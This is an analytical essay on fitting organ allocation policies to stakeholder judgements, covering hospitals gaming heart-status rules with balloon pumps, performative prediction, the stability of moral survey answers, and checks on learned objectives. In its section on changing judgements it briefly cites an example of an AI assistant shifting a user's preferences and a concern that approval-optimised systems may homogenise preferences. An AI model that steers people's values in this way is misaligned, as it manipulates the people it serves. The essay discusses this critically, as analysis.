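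*Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock*, a 2020 study of patients whose hearts had suddenly become too weak to supply the body, found that the use of temporary devices such as balloon pumps rose from 25% to 43% at transplant centres after the policy changed. It stayed the same at hospitals that do not perform transplants, which is the best evidence that balloon pumps did not simply become more popular everywhere. In *Exploring Physician Perceptions*, a survey of about 120 heart failure cardiologists and surgeons, 84% reported using more temporary devices to achieve a higher status. This is weaker evidence because the survey was small and those unhappy with the policy may have been keener to answer.

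Doctors had predicted this. OPTN/UNOS's *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* (2018) records a warning from the public comments of 2016 that clinicians would "treat to the priority". The heart committee found that waiting patients with balloon pumps had death rates comparable to those of other patients proposed for status 2, and kept the pump in that status with stricter criteria. Carmack reports that, three years after the change, the death rate of pump patients was closer to that of status 3. The committee's data had been accurate, but they described the patients who received pumps when a pump brought less priority.

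Faster transplants also reduce deaths on the list, but the rest of status 2 also received them, so they probably do not explain the whole difference. The balloon pump was one of several weak markers. James and Smith describe a study of 3,638 status 2 candidates in which several other groups, including those listed by exception, fared about as well as status 3 patients on high-dose inotropes.

### What happens to the weight

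Suppose that 100 patients are waiting for a heart and 5 of them are urgent. All 5 have a device, and so do 2 others, so 5 of the 7 patients with a device (71%) are urgent. A public survey finds that people want urgent patients to come first, so the policy's designers give 10 points to anyone with a device, because it is the best marker of urgency they have. Hospitals respond by fitting devices to more patients, until 20 patients who are not urgent have one. Now 5 of the 25 patients with a device (20%) are urgent.

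If three hearts arrive and go to device patients at random, on average 2.1 of them reach urgent patients before hospitals respond to the policy and 0.6 afterwards. The policy still gives 10 points for a device, but the relation between the device and urgency has changed, which makes this a concept shift. A new survey would not fix the problem, because people would still want urgent patients to come first. Asking people about outcomes instead would not prevent it either if the designers still treated a device as a sign of urgency in their survival model.

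### Who changes, and at what cost

Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning that studies people who alter their features to get a better result from a rule. The standard example is a lender predicting who will default. Applicants weigh the benefit of approval against the difficulty of altering what the lender sees, so those just short of the cut-off have the most reason to act. Anagnostides and colleagues apply the idea to heart allocation and call the result "the device game".

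Suppose that urgency runs from 0 to 100, and that priority should go to patients at 60 or above. Overstating a patient's urgency takes doctors 1 unit of effort per point, and priority is worth 8 units to them. If the cut-off is 60, every patient whose true urgency is 52 or more will get priority. A designer who knows this can move the cut-off to 68. Doctors will then overstate urgency for patients between 60 and 68 but not for those below 60, so priority goes only to patients at 60 or above.

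The drawback is that every patient between 60 and 68 has to undergo a treatment only to satisfy the rule. A borrower might just have to do some paperwork, but a balloon pump can cause bleeding and deprive the abdominal organs of blood. The designer also has to know the costs and benefits, which probably differ between hospitals.

### Does refitting the policy help?

The obvious response to an induced shift is to collect new data and refit the policy. *Performative Prediction* (2020) sets out a theory of when this works for models that change the data on which they will next be judged. In the language of allocation, let V(π, π′) be the utility of policy π under the conditions that policy π′ creates. A policy S is stable if it is optimal for the data it generates:

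V(S, S) ≥ V(π, S) for every available policy π

Refitting leaves a stable policy as it is. The best policy, B, is the one that does best when each policy faces the conditions it creates itself:

V(B, B) ≥ V(π, π) for every available policy π

In the device example, suppose that every year the designers set the device's points to 10 times the share of device patients who are urgent, and that hospitals fit two unneeded devices for each point. In the first year, the device gets 7.1 points. Hospitals respond by fitting about 14 unneeded devices, which lowers the share of urgent patients to 26%, so the device gets 2.6 points the next year. The points then go to 4.9, 3.4 and 4.2, and settle near 3.9. Suppose instead that hospitals ignore anything below 5 points and fit 20 unneeded devices for anything above. The points then alternate between 7.1 and 2 indefinitely.

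The difference is how sharply people respond. The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) gives the general condition. Repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount. The loss function is the measure of error that fitting minimises. β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the loss, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. Each refit moves the model at most εβ/γ times as far as the refit before. If this ratio is 0.6, the steps shrink by at least 40% each time and the model settles. A convex loss, which never curves downwards, does not guarantee this, because when the loss is nearly flat, a small change in the data can move the best model a long way.

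*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers long sequences of decisions, such as those in allocation. In its setting, a stable policy always exists, but repeated optimisation may not reach it. It converges if designers add a penalty for concentrating on a few situations and actions, and if the environment responds only weakly to the policy. The resulting policy is stable for the penalised objective, but may not be for the one people wanted. To apply this result to organ allocation, designers would need to estimate how strongly hospitals respond, and the threefold rise in balloon pumps suggests that the response can be large.

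Even if the process settles, it can settle on the wrong rule. Suppose that designers can give priority either to patients with a device or to patients with a certain blood test result. Suppose also that devices improve the blood readings, so the test becomes less informative when many patients have a device. The table gives the share of priority patients who are truly urgent under each rule.

| Conditions | Priority by device | Priority by blood test |
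|---|---|---|
| Created by the device rule | 20% | 15% |
| Created by the blood test rule | 71% | 50% |

Designers who start with the blood test rule will find in their records that devices were the better marker, at 71% against 50%, and switch. Hospitals then fit more devices, and the device rule falls to 20%. The blood test would now achieve only 15%, so the designers keep the device rule. That rule is stable, so refitting never leads them back to the blood test rule, even though it achieved 50% when it was in use.

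*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier methods, which aim only for stable policies, and proposes a method designed to find the best one. Any such method has to account for how conditions respond to the policy. In organ allocation, this means predicting what hospitals would do under untested rules, or trying the rules on patients.

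### Refused offers and organs out of sequence

Hospitals can also respond by refusing organs. Twice a year the SRTR publishes ratings of transplant centres based on deaths on the waiting list, the transplant rate and the one-year survival of transplanted organs. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that this discourages risky transplants, because one failure can damage a centre's rating more than one success improves it. In heart records from 2010 to 2024, they found that acceptances rose in May, just after the April reporting deadline. The change was small, and they say a causal analysis is still needed.

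They also found that small centres accept offers at a rate nearly 50% higher than large centres do. A policy that redirected offers from small centres to large ones could therefore produce more refusals even if no centre changed its behaviour. Some refusals may correct a poor ranking, and a better policy would reduce those.

Organs deteriorate while staff work through refusals, which is one reason procurement staff offer some organs out of sequence. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the share of kidneys allocated this way rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023. Anyone designing a policy from the 2020 records would have assumed that almost every kidney followed the ranking. By 2023, the ranking no longer determined who received nearly one in five kidneys, whatever weights it used.

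The kidney policy probably caused part of this rise. Since March 2021 it has offered kidneys to patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital, which made placing them more complicated. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* attributes the rise to this complication and to federal measures that hold procurement organisations accountable for how many of their organs are transplanted. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* adds that staff were recovering more organs of lower predicted quality, which are harder to place.

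*Fixing a Mismatch* argues that proper use of out-of-sequence allocation saves organs that would otherwise go to waste, and that a rule sending older kidneys to older local patients would bring many such cases back into sequence. Anagnostides and colleagues reply that discards rose over the same period, and that the organs tend to go to more affluent patients. The rise in discards is weak evidence either way, because staff were also recovering riskier organs. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* adds that kidneys leave the sequence for many different reasons and so do not form a uniform group.

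Federal officials began to scrutinise out-of-sequence allocation in 2025, and the share of all organs allocated this way fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026. Procurement staff can evidently change their behaviour quickly, but they are still under pressure to place more organs. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026), the federal rule of 3 November 2026 keeps the performance ratings and will probably open 35 service areas to competition. Staff therefore have reasons both to follow the ranking and to abandon it, so the share may change again.

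### Strategic answers

People can also change their behaviour before a policy exists, if they know that their answers will help to set it. Anagnostides and colleagues give the example of staff at a small rural centre, who benefit if organs travel widely, and staff at an urban centre, who benefit if they do not. Each group has a reason to misstate how much distance matters. Centres also have a reason to favour whichever survival measure, one-year or five-year, makes their results look better.

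Averaging people's preferred weights gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose that nine people want a weight of 0.10 on distance and a tenth person wants 0.20. If everyone is honest, the average is 0.11. If the tenth person instead asks for a weight of 1, as though only distance mattered, the average becomes 0.19, close to the 0.20 that person wanted. The median would be 0.10 in both cases, but medians taken separately for each objective may not add up to 1, and rescaling them so that they do can again give people a reason to exaggerate.

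Anagnostides and colleagues cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, as a sign that the problem has no complete solution. It shows that when a vote has three or more possible results, any rule that allows each of them to win will sometimes reward a dishonest vote, unless one voter decides everything. The theorem does not establish how often this happens or how much harm it does.

There is little direct evidence of strategic answers in the transplant surveys. The groups in the OPTN's heart survey gave similar weights to nearby candidates, but an average for all hospital staff would hide a disagreement between rural and urban centres. Zilberstein and colleagues' 26 participants had little reason to exaggerate, since their answers would not set a real policy. If a transplant network adopted it, the method's ten extra questions would not catch exaggeration, because a person could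 answer them consistently using false weights.

### Gaming or good medicine?

Khazanie and Drazner object to the word "gaming". They argue that a doctor's first duty is to the patient, and that a doctor who interprets the rules more strictly than others do puts that patient at a disadvantage. They concede that programmes also gain money and reputation from doing more transplants. Anagnostides and colleagues add that the statuses are crude and that experienced doctors notice signs of danger the rules leave out, so using a balloon pump may correct the patient's place in the queue.

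Some results fit this account. Huckaby and colleagues found that pump patients had similar characteristics before and after the policy change, and that the share surviving to transplant rose from 76.4% to 89.8%. James and Smith take the similarity as reassurance about gaming. The surgeon Arman Kilic, who co-wrote Huckaby's study, also co-wrote a later paper by Anagnostides and colleagues that cites the same threefold rise as an example of manipulation. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* reports fewer deaths and less deterioration among high-urgency candidates since 2018, with similar survival three years after the transplant.

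But patients with a pump get a heart sooner, so survival to transplant would improve whether or not they needed the pump. That figure also leaves out the patients whom pump patients overtook on the waiting list. If doctors had mainly been correcting patients' statuses, pump patients should have been in about as much danger as the rest of status 2. Carmack's figures suggest that they were in less danger on average, although the correction may have been right for many individuals.

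A doctor who fits a pump out of concern for a patient weakens the device as a marker of urgency just as much as one who does it to improve the programme's figures. Motives still matter when designing a remedy, because penalties aimed at cheating would also fall on doctors exercising judgement.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to use features that are harder to manipulate. Liver allocation policy once gave priority to patients in intensive care, and many hospitals routinely admitted people there solely to move them up the list. In 2002 the OPTN adopted a score based on laboratory values, including bilirubin and creatinine. OPTN/UNOS judges that this considerably reduced manipulation. Doctors could still start dialysis early or raise a patient's creatinine with unnecessary diuretics, but OPTN/UNOS does not expect this to be common.

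This loses information, since in the made-up example the device was a better marker than the blood test until hospitals responded to the policy. For hearts, a continuous score would also remove the large jumps in priority between statuses, but Anagnostides and colleagues note that doctors could still manipulate its inputs.

Another remedy is to demand more proof. Carmack explains that the heart committee considered moving balloon pumps to status 3 but decided against it because the pump is cheap, quick to insert and the right treatment for many patients. It instead proposed requiring hospitals to show first that inotropes had failed, except in emergencies, and then every 14 days that the patient could not come off the pump. The board approved the change on 4 December 2023, according to OPTN's notice of the same title (2023). Between 65% and 83% of the 2,206 balloon pump listings from the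 policy's first three years would not have met the new requirement. That range probably overstates the effect, since doctors could have tried inotropes first if they had known of the rule. After commenters pointed out that inotropes can cause dangerous heart rhythms, the committee exempted patients who develop such rhythms.

The committee applied the same test to other pumps that doctors insert through a blood vessel, to stop hospitals from switching devices. This concern was reasonable, because *The changing landscape of temporary mechanical circulatory support* (2026) reports a dramatic increase in the use of one such pump, the Impella, after the 2018 policy. Survival 90 days after transplant was 95% in 2019 and 94.8% in 2024, so the change in devices did no visible harm to recipients.

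Stricter criteria may also push hospitals towards exception requests, as the first lung score did. According to *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, exceptions already account for about 30–40% of heart listings, and review boards approve more than 95% of requests. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, a later version of the same study by Ahn, Parker and colleagues, found that more than a quarter of candidates with requests had received a heart before the board received the paperwork, too late for a refusal to change who got the heart.

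Anagnostides and colleagues also propose random audits, with a penalty if a board finds that a device had no clinical justification. Audits deter manipulation if the chance of an audit multiplied by the penalty exceeds the benefit of manipulating. If priority is worth 8, as in the earlier example, and a board audits one case in 20, the penalty has to exceed 160. In theory a few audits are enough, but the penalties must be large.

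Large penalties can harm patients when reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly judge one in ten justified devices to be unjustified, a doctor who fits a device for good reasons faces an expected penalty of 160 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.8, and may withhold it from a patient who needs it. Reviewers are likely to make mistakes about a patient like Khazanie and Drazner's, for whom either treatment is defensible.

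The evidence that Anagnostides and colleagues cite for audits is theoretical. The closest practical evidence is the fall in out-of-sequence allocation once federal officials were watching. That practice was easier to police because each match run records who should have received the offer, whereas whether a patient needs a balloon pump depends partly on a doctor's bedside judgement.

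## Do people keep to the judgements the policy was fitted to?

The judgements behind a policy can change too, but it is hard to tell whether they have. Answers to a new survey may differ from the old ones because people's views have changed, because people answer the same question differently from one day to the next, or because the survey reached different people.

### Telling noise from a change of view

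Survey results can change without anyone changing their mind, because two surveys can reach different mixes of people. Suppose surveys in 2024 and 2027 each ask 100 people which of two patients should get a kidney, and in both years 70% of patients and 40% of hospital staff favour the first patient. If the 2024 survey reaches 67 patients and 33 staff, about 60 people will choose the first patient. If the 2027 survey reaches 27 patients and 73 staff, about 48 will. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) makes the same distinction for whole societies, whose preferences can shift because individuals change or because the makeup of the population does.

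If the same people answer both times, a change in the total can't come from a change in who was asked. If each person has a fixed chance of giving each answer, switches in the two directions balance on average. Nine people might switch from the first patient to the second and nine the other way, which leaves the number choosing the first patient at 60. If 14 people switch from the first patient to the second and only two the other way, that number falls to 48. Noise alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 240 tries.

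Noise can also make it look as if people's views have weakened. In the Bradley–Terry model, if someone picks their preferred patient nine times in ten, that patient's score is nine times the other's. If tiredness lowers this to eight times in ten, the ratio falls to four. This would matter most to a policy that uses the scores for more than breaking ties.

### Repeated answers over two weeks

In two small studies by Boerstler and colleagues, people departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time on controversial pairs. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online research. They analysed only those who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 and 52 people. Each session contained 60 pairs of fictional kidney patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients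 and their traits shuffled.

In the second study, one patient had an obviously better claim in three of the repeated pairs, and participants gave their usual answer for these pairs about 99% of the time. The researchers designed the other three pairs to divide people.

| Controversial pair | Answers favouring patient A | Answers matching the participant's usual choice | Mean time for usual answers | Mean time for unusual answers |
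|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 10.0 s | 11.4 s |
| 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.1 s | 13.7 s |
| 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 9.1 s | 12.4 s |

In the second pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, supports an elderly relative and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, supports nobody and has waited three. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to each of the six repeated pairs.

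The closeness of the choice best predicted whether participants would change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's answers and used them to score the patients. The smaller the gap between the two scores, the less stable the answer, with a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability on the controversial pairs. They point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients could choose either one on different days and still have a settled view. The number of differences between the patients does not explain the changes well, because one of the easy pairs differed in all five traits and still got 99% consistent answers. Haste does not explain them either, since participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

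They also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. The difference between these figures understates how consistent individuals are, because the researchers trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, but the models of the same person on one session each. They also simulated a respondent who always followed one fixed rule, and models of that respondent's sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time. Sixty answers are too few to determine a model, so more than half of the disagreement between models of a real person's sessions would have appeared even if that person had been perfectly consistent.

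Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, also analysed kidney choices collected over two weeks. Their data came from the same research group at Duke University, with the same design and almost the same numbers of participants, so this is almost certainly a second analysis of the same survey, not a replication. They tested whether a model predicted choices better when its inputs included how consistently each participant had answered the repeated pairs. Across six tests, accuracy rose by at most 0.2 percentage points and in one case fell by 0.7.

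*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication, though several of Boerstler's co-authors also worked on it. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. They changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6–20% of the time, and again did so most often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Losing 71% of the sample probably makes people's answers look more stable than they are, because those who answer carelessly are also likely to drop out.

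This larger study also tested whether participants' judgements drifted over time. Models fitted to different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was only −0.12, but constant noise would produce no trend. The trend was clearest among the 153 participants who were below the median on both measures of stability: consistency on repeated pairs and agreement between their session models. For this group, a model trained on one session made more and more errors on later questions in three of four tests. If their answers had merely been noisy, the error rate would have been high from the start and stayed constant.

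Some people seem to change how they decide within two weeks. It is less clear whether a policy should follow these changes. The steadier participants came to rely more heavily on the one trait they cared about most. They may have been working out what they believed, or they may have tired of reading eight traits per patient. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

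Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, retested 288 people after 6–8 days on dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Depending on the dilemma, 8–20% crossed from one side of the rating scale to the other. This is similar to the rate for choices between two patients, though the judgement is different. The researchers then invited the participants back to see whether they had changed their minds for a reason, which philosophers would welcome. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, reports that reasons did not easily explain the changes found in this line of work. Most changes over a week or two are therefore probably noise, and averaging over many people, as Zilberstein and colleagues do with their weights, removes much of it.

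### What a fitted model leaves out

People can seem to change their judgements when they haven't, if the model of how they judge is inaccurate. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Each considered three pairs of patients, two of them from Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs, and explained their reasoning aloud.

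Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot express. One thought it mattered whether a patient had children but not how many, because losing a parent is as terrible for one child as for two. Several counted time on the waiting list only once it approached the five to ten years that a patient on dialysis can expect to live. Others counted dependents only if the patient or the children were young, so the value of one trait depended on another. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, most participants said adding up weighted traits was close to what they did, but they couldn't say what the weights were.

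Suppose someone thinks that having children is worth as much as five extra years of life, however many children a patient has. An analyst who shows them patients with no children or one child will conclude that this person values each child at five years. If family sizes on the waiting list grow and a later survey compares patients with one child and patients with three, the same person will treat them alike, and the analyst will conclude that they place no value on a child. The analyst would then wrongly report that the person's view had changed. To rule this out, a repeat survey should include some of the original questions word for word.

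Four of the 20 changed their opinion about whether a trait was relevant while explaining their judgements. One had said that a patient's capacity for work should not count, then realised they were counting it as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted information that the descriptions left out. A person who fills in the missing facts differently on different days will give different answers even if their values stay the same. Twenty interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and people's accounts of their own reasoning are not always accurate. But one clear case of someone using a threshold is enough to show that a linear model can misdescribe a person's judgements.

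Surveys that force a choice also hide indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used earlier surveys, one of which let participants flip a coin instead of choosing, and people did so in most kinds of case. When people had to choose, some of that indecision presumably became the wavering that Boerstler and colleagues measured.

Dickerson and colleagues tested whether language models' judgements match people's, since designers might try to save money by asking a model instead of repeating a survey. They put the same dilemmas to nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models mostly matched the human majority in easy cases, where the patients differed only in age or drinking, but did so less often when traits conflicted. People generally put youth ahead of light drinking, while many of the models did the reverse, and some chose by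 one trait regardless of the others. Across 14 dilemmas, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the eight models with reported figures. The models also hardly ever chose the coin flip, even when the researchers reworded it as "both patients deserve the kidney" or a request for more information.

The 17.3% figure combines disagreement between people with inconsistency in each person's own answers, so it is not a fair standard for one model answering repeatedly. A model that always gives the same answer resembles one person with very firm views, but it is still a poor substitute for a survey, which is meant to measure how much people disagree.

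Training on human answers helped only partly. The researchers took 132 people's decisions on 40 dilemmas each, trained four smaller models on the first 30 and tested them on the last 10. The best model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 76.7%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data (77.6%). The models learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person did flip. All of these models are now old, and current ones might do better. But even a better model would learn from past judgements, so it couldn't show that people had since changed their minds.

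### Evidence over years

A policy may stay in force for a decade, but the repeat-answer studies lasted little more than two weeks. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods but did not measure them. The best record covering many years is of what the transplant system did rather than what anyone thought it should do.

*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) uses American liver transplant records from 1995 to 2020. Its method treats the system as a single decision-maker who, each time a liver arrives, scores everyone on the list by a weighted sum of eight features and tends to choose the person with the highest score. The weights can drift from one decision to the next, and the method looks for the smoothest path of weights that would explain the choices. The method received no information about changes in policy.

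Two of the features were creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail, and INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. Both mattered little in 2000 but much more after the OPTN adopted its laboratory-based liver score in 2002. Their importance fell towards the end of the decade, as more patients received exception points that bypassed the laboratory values, and rose again from 2015, when the OPTN capped those points. Bilirubin, another part of the score, did not gain importance until 2008, perhaps because it counts for less in the score and mattered more once patients were generally sicker.

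Changes in the allocation rules could more simply explain most of the shift in weights, which Hüyük and colleagues describe as the decision-maker's evolving knowledge. The match run sets the order of the offers, so when the rules gave more points for creatinine, more livers went to patients with high creatinine. The weights would have shifted in the same way even if no doctor's opinion had changed in 25 years. The method is useful for checking whether a new rule affects practice, but its results are weak evidence about anyone's values.

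Evidence that moral views about allocation change over years is therefore thin. There is better evidence that an intervening event, such as discussion, can shift these views in one direction. In *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting*, Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999) brought together 60 randomly chosen patients in the north of England in small groups, and compared their views before the first meeting and at the end of the second. At first about half wanted smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs to have lower priority for health care. After discussion, many of them no longer did.

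This matters for kidney allocation because Freedman and colleagues' participants, who strongly favoured light drinkers, answered without discussion. A similar panel might have been more lenient towards heavy drinkers after talking it over. Dolan's study is small and more than 25 years old, and it does not show whether participants' new views lasted.

### Which judgements should count?

When people's later judgements differ from the ones the policy was fitted to, designers have to decide which to follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant influences her until she eats unhealthily without guilt. She would have been horrified by this at the start but approves of it at the end, so her judgement of the assistant depends on when she is asked.

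The case for using the newest judgements is that the policy affects the people who hold them. Many of those who answered a survey ten years ago will no longer be waiting for an organ, and some will have died. Newer respondents may also know more because they have seen what the policy does.

The policy may partly shape new judgements. Suppose that people want a weight of 0.04 on distance, that the policy uses 0.10, and that each year people's views move a fifth of the way towards whatever weight is in use. After five years they will want about 0.08, and a repeat survey will make the policy look as if it had been nearly right from the start. If the policy had used 0.20 instead, they would have come to want about 0.15. Agreement with the policy would grow in both cases, so the survey could not show whether the policy was good or people had just got used to it. Refitting a policy to data that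 it generated has the same problem.

How strongly people adapt to an allocation rule is unknown, and the figure of a fifth is made up. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* raises another concern, that a system optimised for approval could have an incentive to make people's preferences more alike, because less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy. An organ allocation score cannot persuade anyone, but the organisation that runs it could, because it also publishes the explanations that patients read.

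Old judgements are safer from this influence, at least if they predate the policy. Another reason to keep to them is that people may have relied on them. Someone who gave a kidney in 2024 partly because they were promised priority would have a fair complaint if the OPTN dropped the points after a 2030 survey found the public less grateful. That is a reason to honour the promise to existing donors, but not to keep making it to new ones. Otherwise, the main argument for old judgements is that most differences over short periods are noise, and a policy that followed every survey would keep changing for no reason.

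Another option is to follow the judgements people would reach on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) tests whether a person would endorse the whole course of events, given their preferences at the end. This handles decisions that feel like a sacrifice at first and seem right later. But it relies on the later self's judgement, which in Alice's case the assistant has influenced, and the result depends on when the evaluation takes place.

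*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes cases in which people learn something from cases in which their values change. When people learn, designers can aim for what they would want if better informed. When values change, two well-informed versions of the same person may want different things, and more information does not help to choose between them.

Organised discussion is the practical way to get people to reflect, but the evidence is mixed on whether it keeps them from merely approving the status quo. *Swiss-CHAT*, in which Swiss citizens deliberated about what health insurance should cover, found that they chose trade-offs different from current coverage and from their strictly personal interests. This is encouraging, because people who had only absorbed the existing system would have reproduced it. But Dolan's participants left their meetings more sympathetic to the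 managers who set priorities and less sure that their own views should count. *Solidarity and cost management* notes that American participants became more willing to abide by a group's decision even when they had chosen differently themselves. This willingness helps a policy survive disagreement, but a designer should not record it as a change in what people want.

None of the three sets of judgements should always take precedence, so the reason they differ is a better guide than when they were made. If people's answers changed because treatment improved, the new answers are right. If the answers changed and people can't say why, it is sensible to keep the old weights and ask the same people again a few months later. If the shift persists, and people still support their new answers after hearing the arguments against them, there is a strong case for replacing the old judgements.

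Designers can also check directly for the policy's influence by asking the same questions of people who have not lived under it. For the lung score, they could compare patients who joined the list last month with patients who have waited for two years. The groups would differ in other ways, since the patients who have waited longest are disproportionately those the score serves badly, and they may want to change it for that reason. If even these long-waiting patients had come to prefer the current weights, adaptation would be a plausible explanation.

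## How can a learned objective be checked?

A repeat survey can show that people's judgements have changed, but the learned objective may never have matched them. A policy's results are a poor test of whether it did. Poor results could come from a wrong objective, a weak search for the best policy or, as with the first lung score, a faulty simulator, and a policy may get good results even if its objective is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a program that has learned the order A, C, B. The program correctly goes to A until a change puts A out of reach, then goes to C, the state the person likes least. Checks on the objective itself can find such an error before the change happens.

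### Held-back questions

The most common check is to leave some comparisons out of the fitting and count how many of those answers the learned utility predicts. In the heart study, Zilberstein and colleagues held back 260 answers to random questions, and the fitted weights matched 75.8% of them. That is reasonable evidence about the average question but little evidence about changed conditions, because few random questions resemble them.

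Suppose that 5% do. Then only 13 of the 260 answers test the utility under the new conditions. The usual margin of error for a share p measured on n answers is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 75.8% measured on the 13 answers about the new conditions has a margin of error of 23 percentage points either way, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 53%, barely better than tossing a coin, to 99%. For all 260 answers, the same formula gives a margin of 5 points, but the real margin is nearer 6 because some participants were more predictable than others. To get a margin of 5 points for the new conditions alone, researchers would need about 282 relevant answers, or 5,640 random questions. If they wrote every question for those conditions, 29 people answering ten each would be enough.

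Random questions can also miss an error however many people answer them. In the earlier example, the true weight on years of life is 0.6 and the learned weight is 0.7. If both options in each question are random points between 0 and 1 on the two objectives, the two weights lead to the same answer about 94% of the time. Despite this high agreement, the learned weight leads to the wrong policy after the change in supply. A single question comparing the two new options, (0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.7), would reveal the error.

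*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test set guarantees accuracy only on its own distribution of data, and that optimising a learned objective necessarily moves away from that distribution. Optimisation favours outcomes that score well, including those that score well by mistake.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a paper on training language models from people's preferences, bounds the error after a shift using the error on the training data and a coefficient for how far the policy has moved from those data. A shift can increase the error considerably. If the learned utility is typically off by 0.05, its average squared error is 0.0025. In the worst case, all of that error falls on the 5% of questions that resemble the new conditions, where the average squared error would be 0.05 and the typical error 0.22. The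 bound assumes that the training data cover every situation the policy can reach.

A better test uses questions close to the choices the policy will face. Designers can run a simulator with, say, a fifth fewer donors or more type O patients, and ask people to compare the outcomes of the leading policies. Zilberstein and colleagues note that the sorting phase of their algorithm can use simulated outcomes instead of its usual grid. It would then guarantee only a good choice among those outcomes, not accurate weights, so wide-ranging questions remain better for fitting. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a paper on programs that predict people's preferences, treats overall accuracy as necessary but insufficient. It reports accuracy separately for the original kind of question and each new kind, and treats any loss on the original kind as a drawback. Designers of allocation policies could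 likewise publish a separate score for each set of conditions.

This approach depends on the designers foreseeing the right change. The questions will also be harder, because leading policies often have similar outcomes, and people make more mistakes when the options are close. Accuracy may therefore fall even if the weights are right.

### How often people agree with themselves

To interpret a score such as 75.8%, analysts need to know the highest score any model could achieve. The heart study reports no repeated questions, so this maximum is unknown.

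Asking a question twice gives an estimate. If someone gives their usual answer with probability p each time, the two answers agree with probability

s = p² + (1 − p)²

The best possible model always predicts a person's usual answer. If every question is equally difficult and people repeat their answers 75% of the time, this model is right about 85% of the time, so a model can predict people's answers more reliably than they repeat them. But if people were certain about half of the questions and tossed a coin on the rest, they would also repeat their answers 75% of the time, and the best model would be right only 75% of the time. The best possible accuracy is therefore between 75% and 85%, and analysts would have to ask some questions many times to narrow the range.

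Boerstler and colleagues' participants gave their usual answer about 86% of the time on controversial kidney dilemmas and about 99% on easy ones. The heart study's weights matched 80% of clear preferences. If inconsistency in people's answers limited any model to 86% accuracy, the weights would have captured 30 of the 36 percentage points available above chance, and a more complicated model could add little. If the limit were 99%, they would have captured 30 of 49 points, and the linear form would probably be missing something. The two studies asked different questions, so neither figure can replace measuring the limit in the heart study itself.

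The ceiling falls as the options get closer, so the repeated questions must be as hard as the test questions. Participants who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are. A person can also make the same mistake consistently, for example by always reading a longer distance as better.

### Tests of logic

A learned objective should prefer an outcome that is better on every criterion. A linear utility with no negative weights does this automatically, so for Zilberstein and colleagues' model the test would check the participants' choices. Participants who choose the worse option may have stopped paying attention, or they may disagree with the designers about which direction is better. Someone who wants hearts shared across the whole country might see more miles as better, and an algorithm that rules out negative weights could only give miles a weight near zero. A language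 model used as the objective is not guaranteed to follow the rule, so designers would need to test it on many pairs with an obvious winner.

Preferences should also not be circular. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can match all three answers. Some circles appear by chance, however. If a person has a fixed ranking and each answer matches it with probability p, the chance of a circle among three options is p(1 − p), or about 12% when p is 0.86. With pure guessing it is 25%. Only a rate of circles above chance suggests that the person's values do not fit a single utility function.

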